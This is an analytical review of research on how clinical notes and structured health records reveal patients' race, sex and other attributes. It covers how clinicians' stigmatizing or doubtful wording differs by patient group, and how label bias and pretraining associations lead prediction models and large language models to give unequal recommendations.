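Adam and colleagues asked 42 physicians to read ten redacted notes from MIMIC, five about Black patients and five about White patients, and to guess each patient's race. The physicians were right 54 percent of the time, slightly better than chance. They correctly identified 70 percent of the White patients but only 37 percent of the Black patients, mainly because they tended to guess White. They described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. When they reported having "some idea", they were right only 40 percent of the time, though there were only 43 such answers. The physicians agreed with one another barely more often than expected by chance.

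The physicians' score of about 50 percent is good evidence that race is not obvious to a clinician reading a single redacted note. It does not show that the model would have done better on the same notes, because the researchers chose four that the model had classified correctly, four that it had classified incorrectly and two for which its prediction was uncertain. The model would therefore also have scored about 50 percent. The best model also used every nursing note from a patient's stay, whereas the physicians saw only one note per patient.

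A reviewer may not recognise a racial signal even when software highlights the words that influenced a prediction. For example, "reddened" is less common in Black patients' notes, but it looks like an ordinary clinical observation.

### Why an earlier study found a weaker signal

*What's in a Note?* (Boag, Doss and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of MIMIC notes, found that age and sex were easy to predict but race was much harder. Its best model separated White patients from all others with an AUROC of only 0.62. Adam and colleagues attribute the low figure to combining all other groups into one. A word such as "sickle" may help identify Black patients but does not help separate Asian patients from White patients.

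A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. When one score compares White patients with a mixed group, the AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the groups in the mixture, weighted by their size. Suppose a score separates Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.83 but cannot distinguish any other patients from White patients. If w is the share of the mixed group that is Black, then

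AUROC = 0.83 × w + 0.50 × (1 − w)

In the test data of Chen and colleagues, 63 percent of the Black, Hispanic and Asian patients were Black, which would give an AUROC of 0.71. The AUROC would fall to 0.62 if Black patients made up about 36 percent of the mixed group. That is possible if the group also included many patients whose race was recorded as "other" or unknown. Otherwise, differences in the notes or models must explain part of the gap between the two studies.

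### Predicting race in order to check for disparities

Hospitals cannot check whether a model works equally well across racial groups if they have not recorded patients' race. Abulibdeh, Lin and colleagues in Toronto therefore tested whether models could infer race from clinical notes, in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in February 2026. The study compared two kinds of model, according to *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, a summary by UHN, the hospital network where Abulibdeh works. Transformers, the family that includes BERT, treated the text as one continuous sequence, while a hierarchical convolutional neural network followed the record's structure, with sentences grouped into notes and notes into visits.

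The hierarchical model was more accurate and performed more equally across groups. Neither UHN's summary nor the researchers' post, *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, gives the accuracy for each group, so the size of the advantage is unclear from them. The researchers attribute the advantage to context that a model loses when it treats years of notes as a single stream. Some of the transformers tended to predict the most common race too often.

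The researchers also trained versions of the models with a fairness penalty based on equalized odds. In general form, such training minimizes

prediction error + λ × difference in error rates between groups

where λ sets how much the difference counts. Because these models predict race itself, a disparity means that a model recognises patients of some races less reliably than others. The penalty substantially reduced disparities in some transformers, especially those with severe disparities to begin with. In other models it lowered accuracy or made training unstable. A likely reason is that a model with a large gap has more to gain from the penalty. If the gap is already small, or the notes contain too little information to close it, the penalty mostly pulls the model away from its most accurate predictions.

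Even where the penalty narrowed the main gaps, differences remained between groups defined by combinations of race, sex and age. The post reports that the small size of some groups could not fully explain these differences. The disparities also depended on what clinicians recorded, how explicitly and for which patients, and a penalty cannot recover information missing from the notes.

If notes identify some groups more reliably than others, average recoverability across groups can hide how strongly the notes reveal membership in one of them. An audit should therefore report recoverability separately for each group.

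### Sex, age, insurance and language

Sex is much easier to recover than race. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, studied 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They removed identifying details with standard software that follows the Safe Harbor rule, a US privacy standard that lists 18 kinds of identifier. They then trained a BERT model to predict six attributes from the remaining text. The model predicted sex with more than 99.7 percent accuracy. Sex is not one of the 18 identifiers, so words like "she", "his" and "pregnant" remain in the text.

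The model also did better than chance at predicting insurance type (public or private) and whether a patient lived in a richer or poorer area, even after training on only 1,000 examples. Part of the insurance result may reflect age, because the public category includes Medicare. Notes usually reveal age, since clinicians often begin with the patient's age and sex.

Words in notes may identify patients who speak little English, but the evidence is indirect. In Adam and colleagues' Columbia data, "Russian" was the strongest predictor of White race, and "Hebrew" was also among the top ten. An audit that compared only Black and White patients would count Russian speakers as White, so it could miss errors that affect them because of a language barrier.

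Developers often include age and sex, and sometimes insurance, as inputs. What notes reveal about these attributes therefore matters mainly when a developer has left the fields out to keep a model from using them. Removing the sex field does almost nothing to prevent this if the notes remain. Removing the notes as well may not be enough, because *Data Encoding For Healthcare Data Democratisation and Information Leakage Prevention* (2023) reports that researchers could predict patients' sex from the internal vectors of models trained on intensive care measurements.

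### Signals of race in the structured record

Even a few vital signs contain information about race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) used heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from the first 24 hours of intensive care, taken from a database covering 208 US hospitals. They matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients by age, sex, admission diagnosis and severity of illness, so that a model could not identify race from differences in those characteristics. An XGBoost model still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.74. In smaller matched samples, the AUROC was 0.74 for Hispanic versus Black patients and 0.67 for Hispanic versus White patients.

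The researchers then repeated the Black and White comparison with different inputs to find where the signal came from.

| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter, with heart and breathing rates | 0.72 |
| Oxygen saturation from an arterial line, with heart and breathing rates | 0.60 |
| Blood pressure from an arm cuff, with heart and breathing rates | 0.64 |
| Blood pressure from an arterial line, with heart and breathing rates | 0.63 |
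| How often staff measured vital signs | 0.57 |

Much of the signal came from the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Skin colour affects its readings. Its median reading was 99 percent for Black patients and 98 percent for White patients, while the arterial readings were almost identical at 97.6 and 97.4 percent. This signal comes from the device working differently on different patients, not from a difference in illness or a clinician's wording.

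The headline figure does not hold consistently across inputs and patient groups. A logistic regression reached 0.73 with the pulse oximeter inputs but only 0.61 with all the vital signs, although the larger set included the same readings. Among patients with heart failure, the best XGBoost model did no better than chance. The study also included only patients with both arterial and external measurements, who are a small and probably unusual share of intensive care admissions.

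Diagnosis codes may reveal even more. Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018), in *RIDDLE*, trained a neural network on the records of more than 1.5 million patients in Chicago and New York to fill in missing race and ethnicity. The inputs were age, sex and about 15,000 codes for diagnoses, procedures and other medical events. The network classified each patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Other, with an average AUROC of 0.833. It was right for 66.8 percent of patients, compared with 53.2 percent if every patient had been classified as Other. When the researchers deleted 30 percent of the codes at random, the AUROC fell only to 0.800, so the signal does not depend on a complete record.

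Many of the informative diagnosis codes match the words in Adam and colleagues' nursing notes. Sickle cell anaemia and hypertension pointed towards Black and Hispanic patients, while hypothyroidism pointed towards White patients. Other useful codes described care rather than disease, such as routine examinations, laboratory tests and HIV counselling. Diagnosis codes therefore also reflect which services patients received and what staff chose to record. The data combined hospitals in two cities, so the network may also have used local coding habits to infer where patients were treated, and from that which groups they were more likely to belong to.

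### Whether notes add to what the structured record reveals

| Study | Data | Groups compared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues, MIMIC | Redacted nursing notes | Black and White | 0.83 |
| Adam and colleagues, Columbia | Redacted nursing notes | Black and White | 0.78 |
| Boag and colleagues | Notes | White and all others | 0.62 |
| Velichkovska and colleagues | Four vital signs, matched patients | Black and White | 0.74 |
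| Kim and colleagues | Codes, age and sex | Four groups, averaged | 0.83 |

The difference between these figures does not show how much notes improve the prediction of race over the structured record alone. The patients and groups differ, and Velichkovska and colleagues deliberately removed differences in diagnosis that the nursing-note models could have used. No study appears to have measured the improvement by predicting race for the same patients from the structured record with and without notes.

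The answer depends heavily on how much the two sources overlap. Suppose that the structured record and the notes each identify race with an AUROC of 0.83 in the same patients. If the notes only repeat what the structured record reveals, the combined AUROC is also 0.83 and added recoverability is zero. The other case to consider is that the two sources provide independent clues. If their scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

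AUROC = Φ(d / √2), with d² = d_s² + d_n²

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d_s and d_n are the distances between the two groups' average scores from the structured record and the notes, in standard deviations, and d is the distance when the scores are combined. An AUROC of 0.83 corresponds to a distance of about 1.35. Combining two such sources gives a distance of 1.91 and an AUROC of 0.91, so the notes would add 0.08.

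The true figure is probably between these extremes, because many of the words that identify race have counterparts in the structured record. Diseases have codes, and MIMIC-III's admission records include language, religion and marital status. A model that receives all these fields would learn little more about race from "hypertension", "Russian" or "kosher". Descriptions of skin, relatives and behaviour are less likely to have a structured equivalent. If a developer leaves out the language and religion fields, as many do, notes can still supply that information.

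In the closest available measurement, Jiang and colleagues predicted which of New York's five boroughs a patient came from, with a sixth category for patients from elsewhere. The AUROC was 0.586 using only the diagnosis, 0.784 using the de-identified note, and 0.828 using the original note with its identifying details. The notes revealed much more about location than the diagnosis did, but a borough is only a rough indicator of race. The diagnosis is also only a small part of the structured record, and adding laboratory values, previous visits and insurance would probably raise the baseline and reduce the gap between structured data and notes.

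Researchers could use MIMIC-III to measure how much notes improve predictions of a patient's race. They would train one classifier to predict race from the exact fields that a risk model receives and another from those fields plus the notes, then compare the two on held-out patients in each racial group. Repeating the test without disease words would show how much of any improvement came from new information about illness and how much came from the way clinicians described the patient.

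## How clinicians write differently about different patients

US studies generally find more negative descriptions and more expressions of doubt in notes about Black patients than about White patients. The size of the difference depends heavily on what researchers count, and notes about Hispanic and Asian patients do not show the same pattern. Stigmatizing language is wording that casts doubt on a patient, blames them or labels them negatively. There is much less evidence on how it affects predictions than on how often clinicians use it.

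### Negative descriptions and doubt

In *Negative Patient Descriptors* (2022), Sun, Oliwa and colleagues searched 40,113 history and physical notes on 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical centre for 15 descriptors, including "refuse", "agitated" and "non-compliant". They trained a classifier on 6,818 hand-labelled sentences to separate negative uses from positive ones, such as "has been compliant", and from uses that did not describe the patient. About 8 percent of patients had at least one negative description.

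The odds of a negative description were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95 percent confidence interval 1.99 to 3.24). The researchers adjusted for age, sex, insurance, marital status, language, other illnesses, COVID-19 test results, and the setting, length and date of the visit. Excluding patients with delirium, substance use or psychiatric diagnoses raised the odds ratio to 2.88. Per 100 patients, Black patients had 5.6 more notes with negative descriptions than White patients did. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, negative descriptions became less common after the pandemic began in March 2020.

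These adjustments do not account for what patients did. If Black patients declined treatment more often, perhaps because they distrusted the hospital, part of the difference would reflect real refusals. The wording could still be unfair, because "refused" implies the patient is at fault and leaves out the reason.

Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, studied only clinicians' expressions of doubt about patients, using 13 million notes from one mid-Atlantic health system. They separated doubts about a patient's sincerity ("insists", "claims") from doubts about the patient's ability to give a history ("poor historian"). The table gives each group's odds of being doubted relative to White patients, adjusted for age, gender, insurance, interpreter use, substance use disorder, severe mental illness, department and type of clinician.

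| | Any doubt | Doubt about sincerity | Doubt about competence | Praise for competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Asian | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

Overall, expressions of doubt were no more common in notes about Hispanic patients than in notes about White patients, and they were less common in notes about Asian patients. Terms such as "drug seeking" were less common in notes about Black patients than in notes about everyone else. Explicit doubt was rare, appearing in about 1.1 percent of notes about Black patients and 0.7 percent of notes about White patients.

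### Birth and diabetes notes

In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify sentences in context in the notes of 18,646 patients who gave birth at two hospitals in the northeastern United States. The model flagged stigmatizing language in the notes of 54.9 percent of Black patients and 46.7 percent of White patients. The odds ratio for Black compared with White patients was 1.39 before adjustment, 1.22 after adjustment for age, marital status, insurance and language, and 1.16 (1.03 to 1.31) after further adjustment for the number of previous births, mode of birth and length of pregnancy. After that last adjustment, Black patients were no longer significantly more likely to have "difficult patient" language in their notes.

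Black patients also had more positive language, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.20. More notes could explain part of both results, because each extra note is another chance for either kind of sentence to appear. The researchers analysed shorter and longer stays separately but did not adjust for the amount of text. The racial categories are also uncertain, because race was missing for 45 percent of patients and the researchers inferred it from names and addresses.

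Some of the stigmatizing sentences also contained facts. The category with the largest racial gap, which appeared in the notes of 11.9 percent of Black patients and 5.2 percent of White patients, included mentions of drug use, unemployment and little prenatal care. Clinicians may write about these judgementally, but such information about patients' social circumstances can also make notes useful for prediction.

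Tabaie, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors*, found a larger difference at two hospitals in Washington, DC. The odds of a negative description were 2.05 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, after adjusting for age, insurance and whether the patient had severe complications or returned to hospital. Among the 851 patients whose notes contained a word on the study's list, the classifier flagged negative descriptions for 61 percent of Black patients and 26 percent of White patients. Those figures imply an unadjusted odds ratio of about 4.4, but the paper reports 2.66, possibly because the ratio covers a different set of patients. The classifier found only 61 percent of the negative descriptions in its test sentences, of which there were about 30.

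Notes can differ in tone without differing in length. Bilotta, Tonidandel and colleagues compared 12,905 outpatient notes on 1,562 patients in *Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes* (2024). Against a baseline of about 870 words, notes about Black patients averaged 21 more words than notes about White patients, and notes about Hispanic patients averaged 16 more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The confidence interval for Black patients, from 17 fewer words to 58 more, rules out a large gap.

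Notes about Black patients contained more negative adjectives and more words that the software linked to fear and disgust. Notes about Hispanic patients contained fewer positive adjectives, fewer words linked to joy and fewer verbs linked to trust, although two of these three differences did not hold under a stricter statistical test. The researchers adjusted only for age. The list of fear and disgust words includes "abnormal", "adverse" and "distress", so notes about sicker patients would contain more of these words even if physicians wrote neutrally.

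The physician who wrote the note accounted for 41 percent of the variation in negative adjectives, while the patient accounted for 7 percent. A prediction model that uses these notes may therefore score two similar patients differently because their physicians have different writing habits.

### What word lists count

Word searches can pick up neutral descriptions as well as judgements of patients. A search for "difficult" finds both "difficult patient" and "difficult to draw blood from", so including every use in the Boston nursing notes would have counted difficulty drawing blood as bias. Sun and colleagues had to exclude "non-compliant balloon" and "non-adherent bandage" for the same reason.

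Harmless matches can also hide a real difference. Suppose clinicians make judgemental remarks in 2 percent of notes about Black patients and 1 percent of notes about White patients, while 20 percent of notes in each group contain a harmless match. If the two occur independently, the list will flag 21.6 percent of notes about Black patients and 20.8 percent of notes about White patients, so a twofold difference in judgemental remarks will look negligible.

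*Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how common such matches can be. The study compared drafts that AI software wrote from recorded consultations with the versions clinicians signed. Clinicians' edits raised the share of note sections with a listed term from 21.4 to 24.0 percent. But forms of "control" and "fail", as in "blood pressure control" and "heart failure", made up about 41 percent of the matches in the signed versions. Clinicians added "states" 1,176 times and "poor historian" only 11 times, so the increase is weak evidence that they made the notes more judgemental.

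Researchers also disagree about which words express doubt. Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, include "reports", "denies" and "endorses" because these words attribute a statement to the patient without confirming it. Hulchafo and colleagues classify "endorses" and "declines" as respectful, but Zhou and colleagues list "declines" as stigmatizing. These choices help explain why estimates of how often clinicians use such language differ so much. The table includes *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022), a study of hospital admission notes.

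| Study | Language counted | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Beach and colleagues | Explicit doubt about sincerity or competence | 0.8% of notes |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | Stigmatizing language | 2.5% of admission notes |
| Zhou and colleagues | 251 listed terms | 24.0% of signed note sections |
| Lee and colleagues | 13 expressions, including "reports" and "denies" | 71.0% of admission notes |

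Himmelstein and colleagues found stigmatizing language more often in notes about Black patients for every medical condition they studied. Lee and colleagues, who defined doubt very broadly, still found that Black patients' odds of having a note containing doubt were 1.21 times those of White patients, after adjusting for demographic characteristics, other illnesses and hospital. The direction of the difference between Black and White patients is therefore better established than its size. Software that uses context can avoid some false matches, although George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026) reports that language models still misclassify neutral descriptions of complex illness as judgemental.

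### Two ways wording can distort a prediction

Stigmatizing language can mislead a model about how ill a patient is. It can also indicate which group the patient belongs to. A remedy for one of these harms may not fix the other.

A word misleads a model when it carries different information about different patients. For example, clinicians might call White patients "noncompliant" mainly when they have missed medication, but apply the word to Black patients on weaker evidence. If 30 of 100 White patients and 20 of 100 Black patients described this way later have the event being predicted, a model that treats the word identically for everyone would predict a risk of 25 percent for both groups, five points too low for the White patients and five points too high for the Black patients.

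A word acts as a marker when the model uses it to infer a patient's group and then shifts the score towards that group's average outcome. The word need not be judgemental. For example, "family members" was more typical of Black patients' notes in the Boston data, and a model could use it as a marker. Deleting insults from the notes would not remove markers of this kind.

Misleading wording can harm White patients as well, and it creates a group disparity if it is more common, or has a larger effect, in one group. If it lowers the score by the same amount, δ, for everyone whose notes contain it, then it changes the difference between two groups' average scores by

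δ × (q_A − q_B)

where q is the share of each group affected. In Beach and colleagues' data, explicit doubt was about 0.4 percentage points more common in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. If patients were affected at the same rates and each lost 10 points of predicted risk, the groups' averages would differ by only 0.04 points. An audit of averages could miss serious harm to the few patients concerned.

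Deleting judgemental words can also remove useful information. Tabaie and colleagues found that negative descriptions were more common among patients who had severe complications or returned to hospital (adjusted odds ratio 1.40). They point out that agitation can be a sign of low blood sugar, low oxygen or a drug reaction.

### Predicting death with and without stigmatizing words

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes of Biases*, tested how listed words such as "abuse", "combative", "refused" and "noncompliant" affected a model that predicted death in hospital from MIMIC-III notes alone. They trained the model on the original notes, on notes with the listed words deleted, and on notes with those words deleted only where a "central" clinician had written the note. Central clinicians were those who had shared the most patients with colleagues. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

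| Notes used | Patients | Original notes | All listed words deleted | Central clinicians' listed words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | White | 64.1 | 63.8 | 64.0 |
| First 24 hours | Black | 61.1 | 63.7 | 68.7 |
| Whole stay | White | 64.1 | 65.9 | 66.4 |
| Whole stay | Black | 63.4 | 66.2 | 68.3 |

With notes from the first 24 hours, deleting all the listed words shrank the gap in F1 score between White and Black patients from 2.97 points to 0.05, mostly because the score for Black patients rose by 2.6 points while the score for White patients fell by 0.3. With notes from the whole stay, scores improved for both groups.

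Across all patients, however, deleting the words raised precision and lowered recall. With notes from the whole stay, precision rose from 63.4 to 69.6 percent and recall fell from 66.7 to 64.4 percent. Raising the alert threshold can produce the same trade-off, and the paper does not report AUROC, which would show whether the model ranked patients any better.

The results for central clinicians are also hard to explain. Deleting fewer words had a larger effect, raising Black patients' recall from 61.6 to 71.0 percent in the 24-hour test and their F1 score above that of White patients. Liu and colleagues suggest that central clinicians' stigmatizing language is especially uninformative. Random variation between training runs could also explain the results, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

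Liu and colleagues also kept the trained model fixed and deleted listed words only from the test notes. Among notes that contained these words, the share of deaths detected rose from 57.3 to 58.3 percent. Deleting the same number of random words gave 57.2 percent. This test avoids variation between training runs, and it shows a much smaller effect.

Another experiment helps separate the two harms. The researchers added a sentence to every test note, whether or not it was true of the patient, then measured the share of deaths the model detected.

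| Sentence added | Deaths detected |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Patient is Caucasian | 46.0% |
| Patient is African American | 40.6% |
| Patient has a history of drug abuse | 42.7% |
| Patient is Caucasian and has a history of drug abuse | 41.4% |
| Patient is African American and has a history of drug abuse | 36.6% |

Stating that the patient was African American made the model miss more deaths, and so did mentioning drug abuse. Liu and colleagues interpret the combined result as evidence that stigmatizing language puts Black patients at a particular disadvantage. But the gap between the African American and Caucasian versions was about five points with or without the drug phrase, so the two effects are roughly additive. The drug phrase also adds medical information, so its effect may not come from the wording alone.

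It is unclear how many notes the deletions affected. The paper reports listed words in 21.5 percent of the 566,597 notes, but its breakdown by note type adds up to only 6.7 percent. The larger count may still include forms of "fail" and "control", which the researchers had dropped from their list as ordinary clinical terms. In the breakdown, 26 percent of physician notes contained a listed word, compared with 1 percent of radiology reports. The low rate in radiology reports may be one reason why adding them left disparities stable in Yu and colleagues' study.

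The model had no structured data, so the study cannot show how much the wording would matter in a combined model. Laboratory values and vital signs might offset a misleading description, or the model might still give the description too much weight.

### Language models and reworded cases

In a more controlled experiment, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, asked nine large language models to choose treatments in written cases about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The researchers wrote neutral and stigmatizing versions with identical vital signs and laboratory results, and varied each patient's stated demographic characteristics. All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care when the case contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence changed the choices significantly, and more sentences had a larger effect.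 Language expressing doubt reduced treatment the most. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's stated race, gender or age.

This is stronger evidence than the tests on MIMIC notes that wording can mislead a model, but some rewritten sentences also changed the facts. For example, two versions of a note give different reasons for a patient's limited movement, discomfort in one and "poor effort" in the other. Another rewrite replaces a history of pain crises treated with opioids with "is narcotic dependent". A physician might reasonably respond differently to these descriptions. The scoring also measures the intensity of care and the response to patients' requests, so a lower score does not always mean a worse decision. The models chose treatments rather than estimating risks, so the size of the effect may be different in a trained prediction model.

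### Patients with few, short or interpreted notes

When a patient's notes say little, the model's prediction depends more on the structured record and on the average risk of similar patients, so it may be too low for someone whose serious symptoms nobody wrote down. The evidence on how this affects accuracy is indirect. In the veterans' suicide study, notes predicted deaths better for low-risk patients than for high-risk patients, even though high-risk patients had far more notes. Having fewer notes therefore doesn't always make the notes less useful, although the comparison also reflects differences in risk.

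The number of notes can itself influence a prediction. In Liu and colleagues' data, patients who died within 24 hours had about 7 notes each, survivors had 16, and patients who died after more than 48 hours had 32. A model that uses the whole stay can learn from these differences, and might misjudge a patient who has few notes only because staff wrote less. Using the same time window for every patient reduces this problem but does not remove differences in how much staff write.

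Researchers often exclude the patients for whom these problems would be worst. Liu and colleagues removed notes of fewer than 20 words, and Chen and colleagues excluded patients without notes. Their accuracy figures may therefore be higher than those of a hospital that has to score every patient.

In Beach and colleagues' study, interpreted visits accounted for 41 percent of notes about Hispanic patients and 14 percent of notes about Asian patients, compared with 0.6 percent for Black and White patients. Details may be lost when a patient's account passes through an interpreter. Bilotta and colleagues found no significant difference in length for Hispanic patients' notes, but they did not collect data on language, so notes from interpreted visits could still have been shorter.

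Interpreter use may also affect how clinicians judge a patient's account. Beach and colleagues found that Hispanic patients had lower odds than White patients of being called poor historians or similar before adjustment (odds ratio 0.84), but higher odds after adjustment for age, gender, insurance and interpreter use together (1.14). Age may explain much of the reversal, since Hispanic patients were on average 17 years younger than White patients. Neither this study nor Liu and colleagues' compared prediction errors between interpreted and other visits, so they don't show whether notes from interpreted visits make a model less accurate.

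## How group signals in text become unequal recommendations

A model can infer a patient's race without treating patients unequally. Words such as "sickle" and "asthma" help reveal race, but developers want the model to use them to recognise the diseases. The model causes harm only if it also gives patients from one group different recommendations for the same illness.

A model can learn to turn group signals into unequal recommendations in two main ways. The outcomes it is trained on may reflect unequal treatment or diagnosis, which is called label bias. A language model may also have picked up associations between groups and behaviour, illness or care from its pretraining text.

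### A simulation of biased treatment

Adam and colleagues tested label bias by combining real notes with invented treatment decisions. They took all 2,014 adult Black patients in their MIMIC-III data and 2,014 randomly chosen White adults. They gave a random half of the patients an imaginary condition that called for treatment, such as acute pain, so that it was equally common in both groups. They then made White patients with the condition more likely to be treated than Black patients with it. For example, a bias of 10 percentage points meant that 80 percent of eligible White patients and 70 percent of eligible Black patients were treated.

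A logistic regression then learned to predict treatment from the words in the redacted notes and a field showing whether the patient had the condition. Averaged over 100 simulations, the model recommended treatment about 3 points less often for Black patients than for White patients when the training data had a 10-point bias, and nearly 10 points less often when the bias was 30 points.

The condition and the treatment were both invented, so the notes could help predict treatment only by revealing race. Signals of race in redacted text are therefore enough to carry a bias from past decisions into new recommendations. Real notes also describe pain, refusals and other reasons for treatment, and this information could make the gap between racial groups smaller or larger.

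### Why the gap is smaller than the bias

Adam and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks because the model cannot predict race perfectly. A short derivation shows by how much. Let t_W and t_B be the treatment rates for eligible White and Black patients in the training data, and let q be the probability, judging from the notes, that a patient is White. If the notes contain no other information about treatment, the best score for an eligible patient is an average of the two rates:

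s = q × t_W + (1 − q) × t_B

Averaging s within each group and subtracting gives

gap = (t_W − t_B) × (q̄_W − q̄_B)

where q̄_W is the average of q among White patients and q̄_B is the average among Black patients. Suppose these are 0.65 and 0.35. The difference is 0.30, so a 10-point bias produces a 3-point gap and a 30-point bias produces a 9-point gap. With treatment rates of 80 and 70 percent, the average score would be 76.5 percent for White patients and 73.5 percent for Black patients. Notes that identified race perfectly would reproduce the full 10 points, and notes that revealed nothing about race would produce no gap.

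The values 0.65 and 0.35 are illustrative but realistic. If a classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC of 0.83 for the Boston nursing notes corresponds to averages of about 0.66 and 0.34 in two groups of equal size. The averages are closer together when one group is a small minority. With nine White patients for every Black patient, roughly the mix in the Boston data, they would be about 0.92 and 0.72, and a 10-point bias would produce a gap of only 2 points between the groups.

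A threshold can make the gap in recommendations much larger or smaller than the gap in average scores. In the example, every eligible patient's score is between 70 and 80 percent. At a threshold of 50 percent, all of them would get a recommendation for treatment, so there would be no gap in recommendations. At a threshold of 75 percent, only patients whose notes looked more typical of White patients would get one. With an AUROC of 0.83, about 75 percent of White patients and 25 percent of Black patients would be in that group.

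The simulated model received no structured data except the field for the condition. In a combined model, the structured record may already carry the same bias, so adding notes would widen the gap only if they made a patient's group easier to infer.

### Choosing an outcome with less label bias

Label bias depends on the outcome that developers choose. Adam and colleagues cite algorithms that used the cost of past care to measure how ill patients were. Health systems that relied on these algorithms were far less likely to refer Black patients to special care programmes than similar White patients. Prescriptions, referrals and admissions all depend on staff decisions. Death and laboratory results depend less on such decisions, but they are not free of bias. Worse care can raise a group's death rate, and a patient has a laboratory result only if someone ordered the test.

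Earlier models of depression after childbirth often predicted diagnosis codes or prescriptions. Women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened and treated, so models trained on such records could rate White women at higher risk than Black women. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) used a better-measured outcome, the result of a questionnaire that a Los Angeles hospital gave to all patients after a live birth. Its data covered 19,430 patients and contained only structured fields, including race.

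Minority patients were more likely than non-Hispanic White patients to screen positive, with odds ratios of 1.47 on one questionnaire and 1.38 on the other. The models flagged minority patients more often, by an average of 24 percentage points, and missed a smaller share of their positive screens, by 18 points. This reverses the pattern in the earlier models. But the difference in flags is too large to come only from the difference in positive screens, so the models must also have given minority patients more false alarms. The models' AUROCs were low, between 0.60 and 0.64.

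Questionnaires can also have label bias. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that low-income Black women report milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses. They argue that this bias is easier to correct than missing diagnoses, because a hospital can lower the score that counts as positive.

### Associations learned in pretraining

Language models can pick up harmful associations from the large amounts of text they learn from before anyone trains them on a clinical outcome. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Hurtful Words*. They had SciBERT, a model pretrained on scientific papers, complete a sentence adapted from hospital notes about a patient who "became belligerent and violent". The model wrote "sent to hospital" when the sentence described the patient as white or Caucasian, and "sent to prison" when it described the patient as black, African or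 African American.

This one striking example does not show how often such completions occurred. Zhang and colleagues also tested gender more systematically. They continued SciBERT's pretraining on MIMIC-III notes and measured how strongly the model predicted male or female words in sentences about eight medical topics. The number of topics with a significant difference between the sexes rose from two before the extra training to seven after it, and the model favoured male words in all seven.

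The hospital's mix of patients explains only part of this change. Most of the conditions appeared more often in men's discharge summaries, but the model also favoured men for mental illness, where women made up 51.6 percent of patients.

The researchers then used the model's vectors, together with age and severity scores, in 57 prediction tasks. The share of true cases detected differed significantly between men and women in 13 tasks and was higher for men in eight of them. Hispanic patients had a significant gap in seven tasks, all to their disadvantage. English speakers, however, were at a disadvantage in five of the seven tasks with a language gap. The study did not establish that the associations from pretraining caused these gaps. Differences in illness or in the billing codes used as outcomes could also have caused them.

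### Changing only the patient's stated identity

More recent experiments give a large language model the same case several times and change only the description of the patient. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) summarises the largest, in which nine models received 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

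Labels describing a patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ led to more recommendations for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. LGBTQIA+ groups received mental health recommendations about six to seven times as often as other groups. Unnecessary invasive procedures and psychiatric assessments can harm patients, even though greater urgency is not obviously a disadvantage.

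In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with GPT-5 on 500 cases and added a version of each case without a label. GPT-5 did no better than the older GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o recommended it in 41 to 73 percent of cases for comparable groups.

Other studies report how often an answer changes, which is harder to interpret. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped the patient's gender and first name in emergency cases, and between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of answers changed across five commercial models. Such changes don't necessarily produce a disparity. For example, if 15 percent of answers change, half towards more urgent care for women and half towards less, women and men receive equally urgent care on average.

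Language models also change their answers after trivial edits. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they reworded a sentence without changing the gender, it changed 14.1 percent, a statistically indistinguishable share. They then reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on treatment advice. After comparison with harmless rewording, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and about six would be expected by chance at the 5 percent level. The method can detect real bias, since they used it to find a clear gender effect when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

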